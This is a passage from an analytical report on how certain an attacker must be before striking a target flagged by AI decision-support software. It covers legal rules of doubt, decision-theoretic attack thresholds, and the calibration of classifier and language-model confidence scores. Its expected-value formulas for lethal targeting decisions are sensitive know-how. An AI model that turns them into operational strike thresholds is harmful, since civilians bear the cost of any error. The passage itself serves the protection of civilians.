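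*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) quotes a principle from the philosophers Hájek and Hartmann that ruling out a genuine possibility in advance means pretending the evidence is stronger than it is. This principle explains what went wrong with the zeros.

### Candidates outside the known categories

A system also rules out any possibility its developers never thought of. In an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to put a sensible number on the chance that the next object will be more toothpaste, because nobody could list what else might be in the bag.

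A classifier with a fixed list of categories assigns probabilities even to an object that belongs to none of them. Suppose its only categories are depots, barracks and schools, which are equally common, and it examines an agricultural research station. The station's combination of features occurs at 1 in 1,000 depots, 1 in 10,000 barracks and 1 in 100,000 schools. As with the forgotten field hospital, Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed categories, so "depot" gets 0.90 because the features, though very unusual for a depot, are even rarer in the other two categories.

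Many neural networks have the same limitation because their last step makes the scores for the listed categories add up to 1. This limitation is separate from any overconfidence about the listed categories. More images of depots, barracks and schools would help the network tell those three apart but would not solve the problem.

Adding a category for "something else" helps, but somebody has to give it a likelihood. Suppose it has a prior of 0.05. If its members show these features 5% of the time, the probability of "depot" falls from 0.90 to 0.11. If they show them 0.05% of the time, it falls only to 0.84. No one can measure the right figure for unlisted objects.

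Evidence seldom points specifically to "none of the above". In Sudano's example, "unknown" had a belief of only 0.01, and the two methods that removed it from the screen effectively penalised it for lacking direct support.

A system can instead check how well a candidate fits its best category before comparing categories, and leave anything that fits poorly unclassified. Engineers call the general task open-set recognition. However, the system will also reject some unusual depots.

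Ranges and belief functions do not remove the problem, because they also start from a list of possibilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the philosopher Isaac Levi held that every model of uncertainty takes some things for granted. For example, someone who estimates the colours in an urn assumes that they can recognise the colours.

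The law has no separate status for unfamiliar objects, so an object outside the system's categories may well be civilian. If developers have listed military equipment more thoroughly than civilian objects, which are far more varied, most of what they left out will be civilian.

### When evidence supports a belief

It is doubtful whether eight earlier cases are enough to justify believing that the farm is a military objective. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argues that soldiers may not intentionally kill someone unless they reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. Soldiers must meet this minimum before they weigh any harms. In his Just Security article, Haque bases the required belief on "a clear preponderance of reliable evidence".

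"Preponderance" concerns the balance of the evidence, while "reliable" concerns something closer to its weight, or how much evidence there is. At 0.7, the evidence about the farm favours military status, but eight cases are too few to establish that its signs are reliable. On this reading, a commander cannot make up for the lack of evidence by pointing to the target's potential value.

Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, objects that relying on beliefs creates conceptual and practical problems, and would replace Haque's minimum with a preponderance of the evidence. If that standard means only "more likely than not", as courts often explain it, both the farm and the warehouse meet it. The weight of the evidence would then matter only if the standard set a separate requirement for it.

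On the traditional philosophical account, knowledge also requires justified true belief, so a correct answer is not enough. Devitt imagines a soldier who sees Médecins Sans Frontières helping a man and concludes that he is a civilian. The man is a civilian, but the organisation also treats combatants, so the soldier is right only by luck.

An identification can become less justified while its score stays the same. Devitt describes a drone that normally identifies targets with its own cameras, other intelligence and a human operator's confirmation. If it loses communications and has only its cameras, they could still produce the same score of 0.9, but the identification may no longer be justified and the drone may have to withdraw.

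According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Devitt considers this view useful for machines whose reasoning is opaque. Testers can measure a system's reliability without understanding each decision. If the process behind the farm's score is reliable, a strict reliabilist could call the resulting belief justified, even if nobody can tell from eight cases that the process is reliable. But a commander who has to defend the decision needs grounds for thinking it is, and that requires evidence with enough weight.

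Devitt proposes that an autonomous system could act on probabilities for low-risk tasks such as navigation, but should need knowledge, with appropriate human input, before using lethal force. This condition is demanding because knowledge requires truth, and operators can't check the truth independently of the evidence. Even a true and justified belief may fall short of knowledge. In another of Devitt's examples, an enemy feeds a tank crew false images of civilians outside a building, and civilians happen to be there.

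Too strict a standard can also do harm. *The Suspected Combatant Problem* (2026), a conference paper, treats people of uncertain status as the normal case in war and examines criticisms of military AI that assume perfect identification is possible. It warns that too low a standard of certainty would cause widespread unjustifiable killing, while too high a standard would severely hamper combatants, which could also be a moral loss if their cause is just. A rule that required a long record for every sign would make it hard to act on even strong evidence about an enemy who had just changed tactics.

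## How certain must an attacker be?

No treaty states a minimum probability. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to check a target as far as is feasible and to treat it as civilian if doubt remains. Since 1977, lawyers have disagreed about how much doubt forbids an attack. Some say any doubt does, while others favour a standard that varies with the value of the target.

### The duty to verify

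Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Feasible means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. An army may therefore skip a check that would take too much time or resources, or put its troops at too much risk. Wolf points out that this allowance applies only to checking. The ban on attacking civilian objects has no such qualification, so a state cannot argue that obeying it would be too burdensome.

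The duty begins well before anyone looks at a particular target. According to a summary by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), quoted by Wolf, commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and must direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets during operations.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which actual person or object the attack will hit. Sari concludes that the duty to verify concerns that actual person or object and continues until the target has been identified. The argument is about autonomous weapons, but it also matters for software that produces lists of names, because approving a name does not verify that the person a pilot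 later sees is the person on the list.

### The rules of doubt

Article 50(1) requires attackers to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. If attackers doubt whether such an object is contributing to the enemy's military action, they must presume that it is not. Schmitt and Schauss think it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on other objects.

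The diplomats who drafted these articles between 1974 and 1977 did not specify the degree of doubt. They rejected an Australian proposal to presume that a person was civilian until that person's status was "otherwise established", and a proposal from Belgium and the United Kingdom to keep that presumption until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. Some delegates wanted an exception for buildings close to the fighting because they feared that soldiers at the front would not respect the rule.

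In their commentary, three participants, Bothe, Partsch and Solf, say that attackers may not act on mere speculation. Schmitt and Schauss find no opposition to this minimum, but it rules out only attacks based on the weakest evidence.

### Any doubt, substantial doubt and reasonable doubt

The Netherlands gives a person the benefit of any uncertainty "pending proof to the contrary". Haque reports in his Just Security article that Spain and the Special Court for Sierra Leone have taken a similar view. This standard is high and does not vary with the circumstances.

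Taken literally, the Dutch standard would forbid almost every attack because it requires certainty. Under Bayes' rule, evidence can raise the probability that a target is lawful from below 1 to 1 only if that evidence would be impossible for a civilian target, and hardly any evidence is. Schmitt and Schauss argue that states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. The standard is workable if "uncertainty" means a doubt that someone has a reason for, but then people can disagree about which reasons count.

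France and the United Kingdom apply the presumption only if "substantial doubt" remains after commanders have assessed the information reasonably available to them. They add that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. The word "substantial" lowers the required certainty for everyone, and the statement about the commander's duty makes that certainty depend on circumstances. Two commanders with the same evidence about similar buildings could therefore lawfully reach different decisions if only one of them was under fire.

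The Harvard manual, an expert text on air and missile warfare, sets the threshold at the level of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, an ICTY trial chamber likewise held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant. This standard helps a court judge the decision afterwards but gives a commander little guidance on what is reasonable.

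Such a court considers the information reasonably available to the attacker at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general tried by an American tribunal at Nuremberg. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* infers that the law expects more of some attackers than of others. Infantry clearing a trench may have to recognise that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, while a helicopter crew above them would not have to. Decision support makes the rule harder to apply, because a database may contain facts that never appear on the commander's screen, and a court would have to decide whether those facts were reasonably available.

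The ICRC's standard varies most explicitly with the circumstances. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC says the required certainty must reflect what attackers can reasonably achieve, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a wrong decision could do to their own forces or to protected people. In its study of customary law, it also says that "one cannot automatically attack anyone who might appear dubious". Haque takes the ICRC's view to mean that even slight doubt may rule out an attack if the target has little military value and the possible harm to civilians is great. If the value is very high and the possible harm very low, only grave doubt would rule it out.

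These standards often lead to the same conclusion in clear cases. Haque, for instance, thinks the strike on the Razzo homes failed every plausible standard. The standards differ most when the evidence is fairly strong but leaves a real chance of error.

Armies also set standards by policy. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan needed "positive identification" before attacking, which their rules defined as reasonable certainty that a target was legitimate. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" about the target in counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, and the same certainty that no non-combatants would be hurt. Schmitt and Schauss warn against reading such policies as evidence of what the law requires. A government can withdraw them without breaking the law.

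### The American manual changes sides

The 2015 edition of the U.S. *Law of War Manual* said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status and that, in doubtful cases, no rule stopped commanders from acting on the information available to them. Haque noticed that the manual never discussed the duty to verify targets, although the army's 1956 field manual had told attackers to take all reasonable steps to identify objectives as military.

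In 2016, Schmitt and two other scholars called the Department of Defense's denial of a presumption of protection "clearly mistaken", and the department reversed its position on 31 July 2023. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Schmitt quotes the revised text in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* reports the change and a new subsection on verification.

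The manual still allows an attack despite "some doubt", provided that commanders decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. It rejects any fixed standard of proof and makes what is reasonable depend on the circumstances, which may include the time available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. These factors are close to the ICRC's, so the United States has moved to a variable standard, but its position remains far from the Dutch one.

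Readers disagree about how strict the new standard is. Some think it is purely subjective because it rests on the commander's honest belief, while others think the word "reasonable" adds an objective test. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, found the changes significant as legal interpretation but confusing to implement.

The department does not appear to have revised the manual again by December 2026, but related American policy has changed. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme in 2025. The programme, launched in 2022, called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of the risks before an attack. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection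 program. He axed it anyway* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended it against the advice of senior officers, and that the government may partly restore it. The presumption still stands, but commanders may have less of the information they need to apply it well.

### Is the presumption a prior, a burden or a threshold?

Robert Lawless, in another Articles of War post on the revision, separates three legal ideas. A presumption is what a decision-maker must assume until there is enough evidence against it. The burden of persuasion determines who must supply that evidence, and the burden of proof determines how strong it must be. In a criminal trial, the court presumes innocence, the prosecution must supply the evidence, and in the United States that evidence must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Lawless warns that a battlefield differs greatly from a courtroom, but separating the three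 ideas helps in deciding where a presumption belongs in a Bayesian calculation.

A prior is an estimate of how common military objectives are, and the legal presumption of civilian status does not change that. Suppose an engineer built the presumption into the prior by starting every candidate at 0.05. The prior would be fifty times too high in a city where one resident in a thousand is a fighter, and far too low in an enemy barracks, where nearly everyone is a soldier.

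Setting the prior too low can also hide the standard an army is using. Suppose that 20% of the buildings of a certain kind are military objectives, which gives prior odds of 1 to 4, and that commanders require a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The evidence then needs a likelihood ratio of 36. If an engineer lowers the prior from 0.2 to 0.05 but leaves the threshold at 0.9, the evidence needs a ratio of 171. The true probability at that ratio is about 0.98, but the system reports 0.9. The stricter standard may spare some civilians, but nobody has chosen it, and the reported probabilities no longer match how often such buildings are military objectives.

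The burden of proof is better expressed as a threshold, which sets how high the estimate must be without changing the estimate itself. Lawless compares a squad leader in an intense firefight, who may act despite considerable doubt, with a planned counterterrorism strike, where there is time to deliberate and the attackers face little danger. In the firefight the presumption of civilian status becomes "brittle", and Lawless doubts whether a very brittle presumption is still a presumption. If 10% of the people in an area are fighters and the threshold falls to 0.08, an attacker could strike anyone there without any evidence about that person, so the presumption has an effect only if the threshold is above the base rate of fighters.

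The threshold does not determine who has to produce the evidence. Under the American manual, commanders must presume that a person is a civilian if no information indicates that the person is a combatant. A missing record should therefore count in favour of civilian status, and people should not have to prove that they are civilians. In the quarter where 95 of 100 men are fighters, a probability of 0.95 would pass a threshold of 0.9, but an attacker who has the burden of persuasion may still have to produce some evidence about the particular man. The manual does not make clear whether a statistic about his neighbours is enough.

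The presumption is therefore best modelled as a burden combined with a threshold, and the prior should remain an honest estimate. Some lawyers would drop the word "presumption", and Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts call it a misnomer in their Articles of War post. Schmitt supports the revision but accepts that the word could make troops too cautious, since attackers ask whether a target is lawful, not whether they have "rebutted a presumption".

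### Deriving a threshold

Schmitt and Schauss suggest that an attack on a target of uncertain status is justified if the value of its desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the probability of causing it. This harm is what results from mistakenly attacking a civilian or civilian object. Harm to bystanders near a genuine military objective falls under the separate rule of proportionality.

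They break the two probabilities down further. Let p be the probability that the target is a military objective, and D the probability that the attack destroys whatever it is aimed at. Let N, from 0 to 1, be the strength of the link between destroying the target and achieving the desired effect. If G is the value of the effect and H the harm of a mistake, the condition is:

p × D × N × G > (1 − p) × D × H

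If the chance of destruction is the same whether the target is military or civilian, D cancels. Rearranging the rest gives a threshold for p:

p > H / (H + N × G)

The table shows some results.

| Harm of a mistake (H) | Gain (G) | Link (N) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.10 |

Schmitt and Schauss illustrate the link between an attack's immediate result and its aim with the example of killing an insurgent commander to disrupt the group. The commander's death may achieve little if a capable deputy takes over the next day. A weak link reduces the expected gain, so the attacker must be more certain before attacking.

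D does not always cancel. In another of their examples, planners mistake a civilian building for a hardened military one, which the attack would be less likely to destroy. If the chance of destruction is 0.5 for a military building and 1 for a civilian one, with a harm of 3, a gain of 1 and a full link, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.86.

Schmitt and Schauss use their formulas to show which considerations matter and how these interact, and leave the decision to a reasonable commander. They do not derive a threshold themselves, and say that treating the formulas as mechanical calculations "would badly distort our intent". They consider it impossible to put an exact value on the effect of an attack.

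If officers agree only that the harm of a mistaken attack would be between 3 and 27 times the benefit of a correct one, the probability required to attack could be anything from 0.75 to 0.96. A candidate target with a 0.85 probability of being a lawful objective would meet the lowest of those thresholds but not the highest, however carefully the software had computed the 0.85.

But a threshold implies these values even when people refuse to state them. If a decision support system proposes every candidate above 0.8, then by this formula, with a full link, the threshold implies that each mistake is four times as bad as each success is good. The same ratio applies to a senior commander and to a cook who belongs to the same armed group. Schmitt and Schauss want the required certainty to differ between such targets, which is impossible with a single threshold for the whole system.

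### Attacks on people who are probably civilians

The last row of the table leads to an objection Haque raised against balancing in general. If the gain is large enough, balancing would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians.

Suppose that one of nine men is an enemy commander, that nobody can tell which, and that killing him would be worth nine times the harm of killing one civilian. Each man has a 1/9 probability (0.11) of being the commander, which is above the threshold of 0.10. If the attackers kill one man and learn that he was a civilian, the probability for each of the others rises to 1/8, so the formula also permits the next attack. The same happens after each civilian death, so attackers who followed the formula would kill four civilians on average before killing the commander.

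A defender of balancing could answer that the law sometimes accepts the same number of deaths. If the attackers had identified the commander, the proportionality rule might have allowed a strike they expected to kill four bystanders. Haque's reply depends on a moral difference between killing civilians intentionally and killing them as a side effect. The bystanders die because they are near a target, whereas each of the nine men would be the target. This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks only the number of deaths matters, but the law of armed conflict relies on the same difference, since it bans attacks directed at civilians however great the military advantage.

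Haque requires at least reasonable belief, however great the military gain, which would prevent attacks like those on the nine men. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on the stakes. Schmitt and Schauss describe his example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, reasonable confidence is enough. If they seem about to attack a much larger number, the soldier needs only reasonable belief.

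Haque also holds that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death, which would increase H in the formula. If a mistaken killing counts three times as much as a death the attacker fails to prevent, and the numbers at risk are equal, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Soldiers must also accept whatever risk is needed to reach the required certainty, and hold their fire if they are unwilling or unable to accept it.

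Ferzan's alternative minimum, a preponderance of the evidence, would also protect the nine men until evidence singled one of them out. But Ferzan rejects raising the standard above this minimum to reflect the difference between killing and letting die, calling that double-counting. Ferzan would give the difference little weight in any case, because combatants have special duties to protect one another. A soldier who holds fire may be letting a comrade die, which is harder to justify than failing to save a stranger.

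Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque imports ideas from outside the law, and that their own approach is closer to what states and the ICRC say. This is a fair answer to the claim that the law already distinguishes between killing and letting die, but a weaker objection to a minimum level of certainty, which has support in legal sources. The *Galić* judgment, which Schmitt cites with approval, forbids an attack when it is not reasonable to believe that the target is a combatant, and such a belief hardly seems reasonable at a probability of 0.11. In 2016 Schmitt and two colleagues also urged the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status whenever "the preponderance of evidence points to civilian status".

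An attacker can combine balancing with a minimum by applying whichever threshold is higher. With a minimum of 0.5, the combined rule differs from the formula only when the expected gain, N × G, is greater than the harm. Haque worries about these cases, and commanders will feel the most pressure to attack in them.

### Corn's tiers

Corn (2012), in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, borrows a model from American policing. The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and courts require more information to justify a more serious intrusion, so searching a home requires more than a brief pat-down for weapons. Corn proposes that attackers likewise need more information when a mistake would be more serious or more likely. Schmitt and Schauss summarise the resulting tiers.

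| Target | Standard |
|---|---|
| Presumptive enemy targets, such as soldiers and military equipment | Reasonable suspicion |
| Objects normally used for civilian purposes | Probable cause |
| Civilians taking a direct part in hostilities | Preponderance of the evidence |
| Unconventional targets away from active hostilities | Clear and convincing evidence |

Corn presents these standards as the amounts of information a commander needs to hold a reasonable belief. The same belief can require very different amounts, so reasonable suspicion, the weakest standard, may be a less alarming basis for killing someone than it seems. In a battle between uniformed armies, 90% of the people in a trench system might be soldiers. Even before anyone looks at them closely, the probability that any one of them is a soldier is then 0.9, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2 raises it to 0.95. Far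 from any battlefield, perhaps one person in a thousand is a fighter, and reaching 0.95 takes a ratio of about 19,000.

If Corn's tiers instead described the posterior probability, the lowest could allow attacks on people who are more likely to be civilians than soldiers. A system that used the tiers would therefore have to specify whether they apply to the evidence or to the posterior probability.

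Corn does not claim that criminal procedure should govern war or that any test can remove subjective judgement. Schmitt and Schauss prefer a standard that varies continuously from case to case. Tiers are less precise than this, but they are easier to teach and make it harder for a commander to lower the standard by overstating a target's value.

### What is another look worth?

The duty to verify and the rules of doubt affect each other, because an uncertain attacker can often look again before deciding. Decision theory gives a way to estimate what another look is worth.

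Suppose that a correct attack has a value of 1, a mistaken attack does harm of 3, and not attacking counts as 0. With a full link between destruction and gain, the threshold is 0.75. A candidate has a probability of 0.8 of being a military objective, so the balance slightly favours an attack:

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2

Now suppose that a further check gives a positive result for 90% of military objectives and 20% of civilian candidates. A positive result would raise the probability to 0.95, and a negative one would lower it to 0.33. The attacker therefore waits for the result and attacks only if it is positive, which is worth:

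0.8 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.72 − 0.12 = 0.6

Waiting for the check is worth three times as much as attacking now, before accounting for any harm from delay. Among 100 such candidates, attacking at once would hit 80 military objectives and 20 civilian objects. With the check, the attacker would hit 72 military objectives and 4 civilian objects, avoiding 16 mistaken attacks but missing 8 military objectives.

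Delay reduces this benefit but may not remove it. If waiting means that any candidate, military or civilian, has a 50% chance of moving out of reach, the value of waiting falls to 0.3, which is still more than the 0.2 from attacking at once. Attacking at once is better only if the chance of losing the candidate exceeds two-thirds. The candidate was above the threshold in the first calculation, but that alone did not justify attacking without another look.

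A check has value in this calculation only if its result could change the decision. At a probability of 0.99, a negative result would lower the probability to 0.93, still far above 0.75, so the attacker would strike either way. On Wolf's reading of feasibility, such a check would seem to bring no humanitarian benefit and so would not be required. But this assumes that the 0.99 is right. If the true figure is 0.8, the check is worth as much as before, and the attacker has skipped it because of the software's overconfidence, an error the check could have caught.

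Verification can also lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose a candidate with a 0.7 probability of being a military objective falls below the threshold, so the attacker holds fire. A positive check would raise the probability to 0.91 and permit an attack. Among 100 such candidates, the check leads to attacks on 63 military objectives and 6 civilian targets, none of which would have been attacked without it. A check protects civilians only if the attacker would otherwise have struck, so an army that uses more checks to approve more targets may not be sparing more people.

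### Missed targets and misidentified civilians

The people who set a system's threshold face the same trade-off across a whole population. In Wolf's example, a strict rule misses half of an armed group's members. Wolf treats a stricter rule as a possible precaution, which the law requires if sparing more civilians outweighs the military disadvantage of missing more targets.

Suppose the group has 1,000 members. The strict rule flags 500 of them and 5 civilians, so 99% of its flags are right. A looser rule flags 800 members and 200 civilians, so 80% of its flags are right. If the required probability is 0.75, the looser rule appears to pass.

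The average is misleading because it includes the 505 people whom the strict rule had already flagged. The looser rule adds 300 members and 195 civilians, so only 61% of the additions are right. If attacking a member counts as a gain of 1 and attacking a civilian as a harm of 3, attacking everyone flagged has a net value of 485 under the strict rule and only 200 under the looser one. The additional attacks do more harm than good, even though the system as a whole still meets the standard. An army that checks only the overall accuracy of its target list could keep loosening the rule well past the point where the next person added is probably a civilian.

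Wolf accepts that missing targets is a real military disadvantage, and the fighters who escape may go on to kill civilians. But there is a limit to how far this can justify a loose rule. If a system's flags are very often wrong and its operators do not catch the mistakes, Wolf thinks using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids whatever the military advantage. For systems within that limit, Wolf's first precaution is to measure how often the flags are wrong, because nobody can otherwise work out how many civilians a stricter rule would spare.

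## When does a machine's confidence score deserve to be called a probability?

A classifier can produce numbers between 0 and 1 without calculating a posterior, so a score of 0.9 is not necessarily a posterior probability of 90%. Testers can check the scores using cases whose true status they know, the same cases they need to measure how often the system's flags are wrong.

### How a classifier produces a score

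A neural network that sorts candidates into categories first computes a number for each category, called a logit, and picks the category with the highest one. Logits can be any size, so a final formula turns them into scores that add up to 1. With two categories, only the difference between the logits matters. If it is z, the score for "military objective" is:

1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A difference of 0 between the two logits gives a score of 0.50, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Doubling every logit would not change how the system sorts and ranks the candidates, but it would raise a score of 0.88 to 0.98. Accurate sorting therefore does not show that the scores are accurate probabilities.

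Training pushes a network's scores towards real probabilities. Developers adjust the network to reduce a penalty, which is larger when the network gives the correct category a lower score. With unlimited data, the penalty would be smallest when the scores equalled the true probabilities. But training data is limited, and a large network can learn to sort nearly all of it correctly. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that the network can then reduce the penalty further by making its scores more extreme. In the paper's experiments, this made the network better at sorting new images but worse at estimating probabilities.

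A score from 1 to 100 may have even less to do with probability, since it may be a total of points for suspicious features, or a rank. If a score of 90 means that someone looks more suspicious than 90% of residents, and 1% of residents are fighters, at most a tenth of the people who score above 90 can be fighters.

### Measuring calibration

A system's scores are calibrated if they match how often its targets turn out to be military objectives. Suppose testers find 200 cases that a system scored 0.9, and 140 of them are military objectives. The actual share is 0.70, so the system is overconfident at that score. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, because a calibrated system would average 180 out of 200 and hardly ever fall below 165. If the testers had found only ten such cases, seven of them military objectives, they could conclude much less, because a calibrated system would get seven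 or fewer about 7% of the time.

The table adds the system's other scores, for 1,000 invented cases in all.

| Score | Cases | Military objectives | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots the actual share against the score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, but here the points for 0.5 and 0.9 fall below it. The diagram does not show how many cases each point represents.

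Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.06

Because the ECE is an average, it can be low even when there is a serious problem at the top of the scale. A gap of 0.50 that affects one case in a hundred adds only 0.005 to the ECE, even if those are the cases an army attacks. Guo and colleagues therefore also report the largest single gap.

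The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a military objective and 0 for anything else. Lower is better. The system in the table has a Brier score of 0.154, which would fall to 0.144 if its scores matched the actual shares of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7.

Calibration is not enough to make a score useful. In the table, 28% of all the cases are military objectives. A system that gave every candidate a score of 0.28 would have an ECE of zero but could not tell a barracks from a bakery. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, warn about such trivial solutions and explain why the Brier score detects them. It combines three quantities: the uncertainty that comes from the base rate, minus the amount by which the system separates cases from one another, plus a penalty for miscalibration. For the system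 in the table:

0.202 − 0.058 + 0.010 = 0.154

The system that always answers 0.28 has no penalty, but it also separates nothing, so its Brier score is 0.202.

Researchers also use "calibration" for several properties. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) lists three. Confidence calibration, the most common measure in neural network research, is one of the weaker ones because it considers only the category the system chose. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, each with a confidence of 0.9. It answers "civilian" 900 times and is right 855 times, and it answers "military objective" 100 times and is right 45 times. Since 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, the system has perfect confidence calibration, yet most of the people it calls military objectives are civilians.

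### Overconfidence and changed conditions

Small neural networks of the early 2000s were often well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on a standard set of small images in 100 categories. The newer network was more accurate, but its confidence far exceeded its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%.

A simple correction called temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.3%. It divides every logit by the same number, the temperature, which engineers choose using labelled cases kept out of training. In the invented system above, a temperature of 2.6 would lower a score of 0.9 to 0.7 and a score of 0.99 to 0.85. The candidates would stay in the same order, and a score of 0.5 would stay at 0.5, so the middle row of the table would still be wrong. On the image collections in the study, however, temperature scaling usually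 worked at least as well as more complicated corrections.

Guo and colleagues assumed that the cases used for the correction resembled those the network would later be used on. Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when the cases differ. They trained networks on images, text and records of clicks on advertisements, then tested them on altered data, such as images with 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the changes grew, with every method tested. Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered data but much less well on heavily distorted images, and it made results worse overall on the advertising data. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best.

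In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested newer models under more realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner or a new location. They trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks. Averaging the predictions of several networks again improved calibration, as did starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of data. Methods that improved calibration in the new conditions often made it worse in the old ones, so engineers may have to choose which conditions matter more.

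Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial images, which are closer to military surveillance. About half of the models had been trained on such images, and the researchers added a simple classifier to each model. On clear images the models were right 84% of the time and well calibrated. The researchers then added artificial cloud at five levels, the last covering the whole image. Accuracy fell to 34% at the third level and 15% at the fifth, but confidence fell much less. At the third level, the models trained on satellite and aerial images had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.400, and temperature scaling did not reduce it (0.403). Another type of classifier roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images.

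Sending the least confident cases to a human analyst may not prevent these errors. Lehmann and colleagues found that setting aside the least confident 10% helped less as the cloud thickened, and eventually not at all, because the models were confident about many of their mistakes.

Heavy cloud is easy to see, so a separate check could reject heavily clouded images before the classifier scores them. Sensor noise, which caused even larger errors in this study, may be harder to notice. The experiments used artificial changes and did not retrain the image models themselves, which may be why foundation models did worse here than in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues.

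*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) warns that a system that helps identify ships could choose "military vessel" merely because that score is slightly higher than the civilian one. It also says that when the system meets an unfamiliar type of ship, similarly low scores for several categories will show that it is uncertain. That may happen, but operators can't count on it. When Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on handwritten digits with images of something else, most methods still produced confident answers.

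### What language models say about their own confidence

Armies are also adding large language models to their intelligence and command software, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). When a user asks such a model for a confidence score, the number it writes is generated text and may differ from the probabilities the model computes internally as it generates words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain that either measure can be well calibrated when the other is not. They also argue that training rewards confident guessing, because most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

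Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a set margin. For a margin of one year, they gave 34%, but the true probability was about 10%.

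Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Someone who guessed among the four answers and always claimed 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367.

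Good calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which tested models on spotting false statements in generated text, found that calibration depended more on the dataset than on the model. Two GPT-6 models were overconfident by 16 and 18 percentage points on average. On one type of error, the worse calibrated one was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave confidence scores of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated unless the evidence was buried among other material.

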